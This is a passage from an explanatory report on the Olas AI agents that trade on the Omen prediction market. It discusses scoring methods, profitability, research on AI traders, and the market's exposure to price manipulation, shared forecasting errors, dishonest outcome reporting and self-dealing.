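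Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Olas's success rate can't show whether an agent is well calibrated, because it records only which side the agent bet on. An agent that rated an event at 51% and one that rated it at 99% count the same.

Valory's dashboard has a better measure. It scores the market price against the outcome with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no question comes down to

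score = −ln(price of the outcome that happened)

Lower scores are better. A price of 95% on the right outcome scores 0.05, 50% scores 0.69, and 10% scores 2.30. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and Valory caps it at 20. If 68% of questions resolve No, a market that always priced No at 68% would score 0.63 on average. Omen's prices would have to score lower than that to show that the agents know more than how often the answer is No. Olas describes the market as the place where agents deliver their predictions, so a score for the price reflects what Olas offers more closely than the agents' success rate does. Its announcements and Predict page still lead with accuracy.

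### Why an accurate agent can lose money

A trader profits by being right more often than the price implies. If it wins a proportion a of its bets, pays q for each share and stakes the same amount each time, its average return before costs is

a / q − 1

An agent that is right 68% of the time loses about 3% if it pays 70 cents a share and gains about 13% if it pays 60 cents. It breaks even at 68 cents, or at about 66.6 cents after Omen's usual 2% fee. If it also pays one cent for the forecast on a 0.5 xDAI stake, the break-even price falls to about 65.3 cents.

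In a small example of this pattern from Polymarket, a trader won about two bets in three and still lost money. Accrue's profile of the wallet, *olas-atatakai*, lists a 66.3% win rate over 107 trades and a loss of 3.1%, or $6. With equal stakes at a single price, a trader would get that result by paying about 68 cents a share. Only the name connects the wallet to Olas, and 107 trades are too few to judge a strategy.

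### Returns with and without staking rewards

Staking rewards can make Olas's "final" return, which includes them, much higher than its "partial" return, which counts trading alone. For example, an operator who spends 100 xDAI on bets and costs, gets 90 xDAI back, and receives OLAS worth 30 xDAI has a partial return of −10% and a final return of 20%.

The Olas page for its prediction agents displays their average "total ROI", the yield from staking and the accuracy of the last 10,000 trades. Olas defines total ROI to include staking rewards. Its quarterly announcements and June 2026 figures don't give an average return from trading alone, which would be the best measure of whether the forecasts are worth paying for. In January 2026 Olas said only that "in certain instances, some agents realized notable performance results."

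It has been more specific about individual successes. Its December 2025 roundup advertised an "85% MTD aggregate ROI" (return since the start of the month) for agent 2268. The roundup omits the number of bets the agent made and their prices, and "aggregate" may mean that the figure includes staking rewards.

Luck alone could also produce such a result. Suppose 375 agents with no skill each make 12 equal, independent bets at 50 cents a share. A given agent has about a 0.3% chance of winning at least 11 bets, which would return 83% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 375 does so is about 70%. An 85% return over hundreds of bets at 50 cents would be hard to explain by luck, but a few wins on cheap, unlikely outcomes could still produce one. Without the agent's betting record and the results of all the others, a new operator can learn almost nothing from the 85% figure about what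 return to expect.

Omen's pool design also prevents most agents from earning such returns on large amounts of money. Traders as a group can win only what the creator put into the pool, because any other gain by one trader is a loss for another. The pool of 10 Yes and 10 No shares, for example, cost its creator 10 xDAI. If 50 agents each spend 1 xDAI on Yes, pay no fee and turn out to be right, they make about 8.3 xDAI in total, an average return of 17%. If 375 agents do so, they make about 9.7 xDAI, or 2.6%. With the 2% fee and a one-cent forecast for each agent, the 375 lose about 1.5 xDAI as a group, even though all of them were right. In practice, most would see that the price had risen too far and wouldn't buy, so they would have paid for a forecast they couldn't use.

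## Experiments and market design: forecasting skill and manipulation

Olas agents on Omen trade mostly against a pool funded by the market's creator and against other agents like themselves, so even a clear record of profit there would not show how well they forecast. Researchers have given AI models harder tests on busier exchanges and in laboratory markets where the experimenter knows the answer in advance.

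### Trading real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction exchange. For 57 days from January 12, 2026, each model ran every 15 to 45 minutes. Each time, it received current prices, its holdings and its recent results. It could search the web and keep notes, and then it traded or did nothing. Nobody overrode its decisions. All six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8%.

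The models could choose from 29 series of questions, but weather made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, so much of this was a test of weather forecasting. The share of settled positions that made a profit ranged from 15.4% to 51.9%, and models that did more research did no better.

The results also show that a higher win rate does not always bring a better return. On Kalshi, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate, 51.9%, but lost 20.0%. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 had a win rate of 30.9% and the smallest loss of the six models, 16.0%. On Polymarket, where the same models traded from February 9, Grok won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85%, while GLM won 10.5% and lost 0.09%.

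The models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi in the same month, but the 22.6% is hard to reconcile with the account values they report, which imply a loss of about 12% between February 14 and March 9. The models also traded much less on Polymarket, and one didn't trade at all, so part of the difference may come from money that stayed in cash.

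These losses don't show that Olas agents lose money on Omen, because the two markets work differently. On Kalshi, the models often couldn't find anyone to trade with at their price, and they had to beat the prices of a busy exchange. On Omen, traders can always buy from the pool, and the pool's creator subsidises good forecasts. The results are more relevant to Polystrat, the Olas agent on Polymarket. Newer models have replaced all six. Four successors traded simulated money in the last three days of the experiment, too short a time to rank them.

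### Scoring forecasts instead of profits

Profit depends on timing and stake size as well as on forecasting. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, designed a test without any trading. Agents submit probabilities for about seven Polymarket questions per round. Each agent first posts a coded version of its forecasts on a blockchain and reveals them after the deadline, so nobody can copy them. A contract then compares the agent's squared error, known as the Brier score, with that of the market price:

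edge = (b − x)² − (p − x)²

Here b is the market price, p is the agent's forecast, and x is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. An agent that copies the price always has an edge of zero. If the price is 60% and the agent forecasts 80%, its edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 when the answer is Yes, and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 when it is No.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's April 2026 leaderboard is simulated, with model names as placeholders, so it is not evidence about any real model. Their sample-size calculation is more useful. If forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points and Yes and No are equally likely, a test needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an average edge of 0.02. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes four times as many. Even 0.02 is a large edge, because a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would reach it only if prices were typically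 14 points off.

Anyone could run a similar test on Omen, because the Mechs' estimates and the market prices are both public. The 350 forecasts would have to be on separate questions, since the calculation assumes independent outcomes. Olas' *Coding Clairvoyance*, the page for an October 2023 hackathon, lists ten Omen markets closing each day. At that rate, 350 questions would take five weeks, however many bets the agents placed on each. Gnosis's guide for agent developers, on Mintlify, sets a much lower standard of accuracy above 50%, which a program that always answered No might meet.

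### Whether prices combine what agents know

A market price is most useful when it combines information that different traders hold. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether trading by AI agents can produce such a price. Three agents took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. Their private clues together settled the answer, and they traded with an automated market maker that used a different formula from Omen's.

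In Galanis's "hard" version, the answer is Yes only if all three clues are Yes, and each agent sees one clue. Suppose all three are Yes. The first agent to trade knows there is a one-in-four chance that the other two clues are both Yes, so it should move the price to 25%. The next agent can infer from that price that the first agent's clue was Yes, because a No would have sent the price to zero. It should therefore move the price to 50%, and the last agent should move it to 100%. In the hardest version, each agent sees two clues and must draw conclusions from a price that does not change.

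| Difficulty | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Easy and medium | Almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 |

These results come from 1,772 markets in January 2026, with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where more prices ended near 50% and fewer strongly favored the wrong outcome. Prices didn't measurably improve when agents could post comments, had more rounds or were told what had worked in earlier markets.

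Omen's agents have less information to combine, because those that buy the same Mech's estimate share a single clue. Omenstrat also compares its estimate with the price but doesn't revise it, so it skips the inference that moved the price from 25% to 50%. If all three agents in the hard version didn't learn from the price, each would put the chance of Yes at 25%, and the price would stay there even though the answer was Yes.

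### Buterin's case for small markets

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in January 2024 that AI traders could make prediction markets work at a size too small for people. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024), he imagined a market with a $50 subsidy, which people would ignore but thousands of AIs would trade in. He wrote that the reward for any one question may be tiny, but the incentive to build an AI that predicts well in general "may be in the millions". His example was AIOmen, the AI-driven market on Omen, according to Bankless' *vitalik ai in crypto*. He called such uses, where AIs take over as players in an existing mechanism, "the most immediately promising", as quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*.

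Agents do trade in Omen markets worth a few dollars, which supports part of this argument. The large reward for good forecasting hasn't appeared in Mech sales, which total only about $34,000 on the earlier estimate. Buterin's thousands of AIs would add little if most of them used the same model to read the same news.

### Pushing a price

Small markets are cheap to distort. The evidence for this risk and the others below comes from Omen's design and from experiments on other markets, not from documented attacks on Omen.

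Take the pool of 10 Yes and 10 No shares, without fees. Someone who spends 10 xDAI on Yes receives 15 shares and moves the price from 50% to 80%. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth 7.5 xDAI on average, so the push has an expected cost of 2.5 xDAI. The amounts grow in proportion to the pool:

| Shares of each kind in the pool | New price of Yes | Amount spent (xDAI) | Expected loss (xDAI) |
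|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 2.25 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 80% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 60% | 22.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 100 | 25 |

Olas lists 900 markets for the 2023 hackathon, each with 10 xDAI in its pool. Valory's current default funding is one cent per market, and at that level a one-cent bet would move the price to 80%.

The usual reply is that whoever corrects the price profits from the manipulator's loss. After the push to 80%, other traders can spend 5 xDAI on No, receive 15 No shares and bring the price back to 50%. Those shares are also worth 7.5 xDAI on average, so the traders gain the 2.5 xDAI that the manipulator lost. Omen has enough agents to do this, even with a default cap of 2 xDAI per bet under Kelly sizing.

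But agents can correct the new price only if they are still trading and disagree with it. By default, an agent stops trading once it reaches its staking target. If someone pushes the price just before the creator withdraws its funds, the price may never be corrected, because trading then ends.

Correcting a small push also earns little profit. Undoing the move from 50% to 60% in the smaller pool earns 0.21 xDAI before fees and about 0.17 after Omen's usual 2%, enough to pay for 17 one-cent forecasts. Staking rewards help here because they pay agents to request forecasts even when a market offers almost no profit.

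### How long a pushed price lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long the effects of price manipulation last in 817 markets on Manifold, where bots do much of the trading and the pricing rule is essentially the same as Omen's. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they raised the price by 5 percentage points in some randomly chosen markets, lowered it by 5 in others and left the rest alone. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets began at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

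After a week, prices had recovered by 33% in markets with more traders and 17% in those with fewer. They had recovered by 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question and 23% where it didn't. Neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. At the time, users could convert Manifold's currency only into charitable donations, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets with money that users could withdraw as dollars, and prices again recovered only partly.

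Their explanation is that traders treat the price as evidence. In their model, a trader who sees price m changes an estimate p to

λ × m + (1 − λ) × p

where λ is the weight the trader gives to the price. If λ is 1, the push convinces everyone and the price never recovers. If λ is 0, it convinces nobody. Recovery is also faster when there are more traders and when they already agree with one another.

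This suggests that Omen prices could recover faster than Manifold's. Omenstrat's estimate comes from a Mech, so its λ should be close to 0 unless the Mech finds the market's own price while searching the web, and agents that use the same Mech already agree. Similarly, Galanis found that starting a market of AI traders at 30% or 70% instead of 50% had no detectable effect on final accuracy on average, although it mattered in the hardest version. By contrast, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that rich, biased bettors in a simulated election market distorted prices for longer when others followed the crowd or learned slowly.

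Nobody has published recovery times for Omen. If prices there recovered only as fast as Manifold's, most of a deliberate price change would remain when a market that was open for a few days closed.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement among agents protects a price from manipulation, but it becomes a problem when the agents are wrong. If a popular Mech estimates an event's probability at 80% when it is really 50%, its clients will buy Yes until the price approaches 80%. In the pool of 10 and 10, they would together lose about as much as a deliberate manipulator, but their mistake would be harder to correct because agents using that estimate would keep buying whenever someone lowered the price. A false web page could have the same effect if the tools behind many agents relied on it.

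*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) shows how strongly similar agents can move a price. In its simulated market, random traders were replaced with copies of one AI model that had accurate information about the asset's true value, and the price moved steadily closer to that value. If the copies all had the same false information, they could push the price away from the true value just as effectively.

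In an experiment with 14 AI models, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that trading volume rose with disagreement among the traders. Low volume on Omen could therefore mean either that the answer is obvious or that everyone bought the same estimate, so it may give little warning of a shared error.

Human traders can be good at spotting fakes. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2024 Polymarket market on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of Bitcoin. Most true reports moved prices, but a fake leaked email and fake closing credits barely did. However, people traded $44 million in that market, which made checking worthwhile. A market with 10 xDAI in its pool gives people little reason to check, although it also offers little profit to anyone who plants false information. Using several tools with different models and news sources would reduce the risk from false information, and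 Omenstrat does this to a small extent by choosing a tool at random 10% of the time.

### Who reports the outcome

Valory writes the software that opens markets, trades in them and reports their results. The people who run this software may have money on the answer. For instance, after the push to 80%, the pool holds 5 Yes and 20 No shares, so a creator who withdraws them receives 20 xDAI if the answer is No and 5 if it is Yes. An operator who ran both the market creator and the closer would report the answer while standing to receive 15 xDAI more from No than from Yes.

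Rahman and colleagues class Omen's reporting as "optimistic", like Polymarket's, meaning that an answer stands unless someone objects. The bonds protect against a dishonest closer as long as somebody is watching, but they protect less against a dishonest bettor. Someone with 15 Yes shares could outlast the default closer by posting 0.10 xDAI in bonds, and would lose that money only if another person or program objected.

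Traders who hold No have just as much reason to object, and the doubling bonds soon make a dispute over 15 xDAI expensive for whoever submitted the false answer. But Omenstrat is built to buy shares and collect winnings, so its operator would have to notice the false answer and respond separately.

Buterin proposed a similar division of labour, in which AIs would take part in the early rounds of a dispute and people would step in only after both sides had committed large sums. Olas closers can handle the early rounds, but by default they drop out long before the sums are large enough to attract attention, and arbitration costs too much to use at that stage. Operators could let closers post larger bonds, but a closer that had received a wrong answer from its Mech would then stake more money against the people trying to correct it.

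### Trading with oneself

In the 2023 hackathon, Kleros offered prizes in its PNK token, worth about $5,000 in total, to the agents with the highest profits between October 16 and 30. According to Olas, Kleros reserved the right to exclude anyone who raised an agent's profit by losing money to it from another account.

The figures for the push show how this could work. One account spends 10 xDAI on 15 Yes shares, and the agent then spends 5 xDAI on 15 No shares. One set of shares pays out, so the owner of both accounts gets back the 15 xDAI spent and loses only about 0.31 xDAI in fees. The agent makes 10 xDAI if the answer is No and loses 5 xDAI if it is Yes. If Yes has a 50% chance, the agent makes an average profit of 2.5 xDAI without any forecasting skill.

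Staking rewards don't depend on profit, so they give operators no reason to do this, although a contest or an advertised ranking by profit would. Staking rewards could encourage a different kind of self-dealing. An operator who owned both a trader and a Mech could pay itself for the requests that count toward the staking target, if the staking contract accepted that Mech.

Anyone can search the blockchain for pairs of wallets that got their money from the same source and repeatedly took opposite sides of a market within minutes of each other. Such a pattern would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove cheating, since two agents with the same owner can also take opposite sides simply because they use different Mechs.
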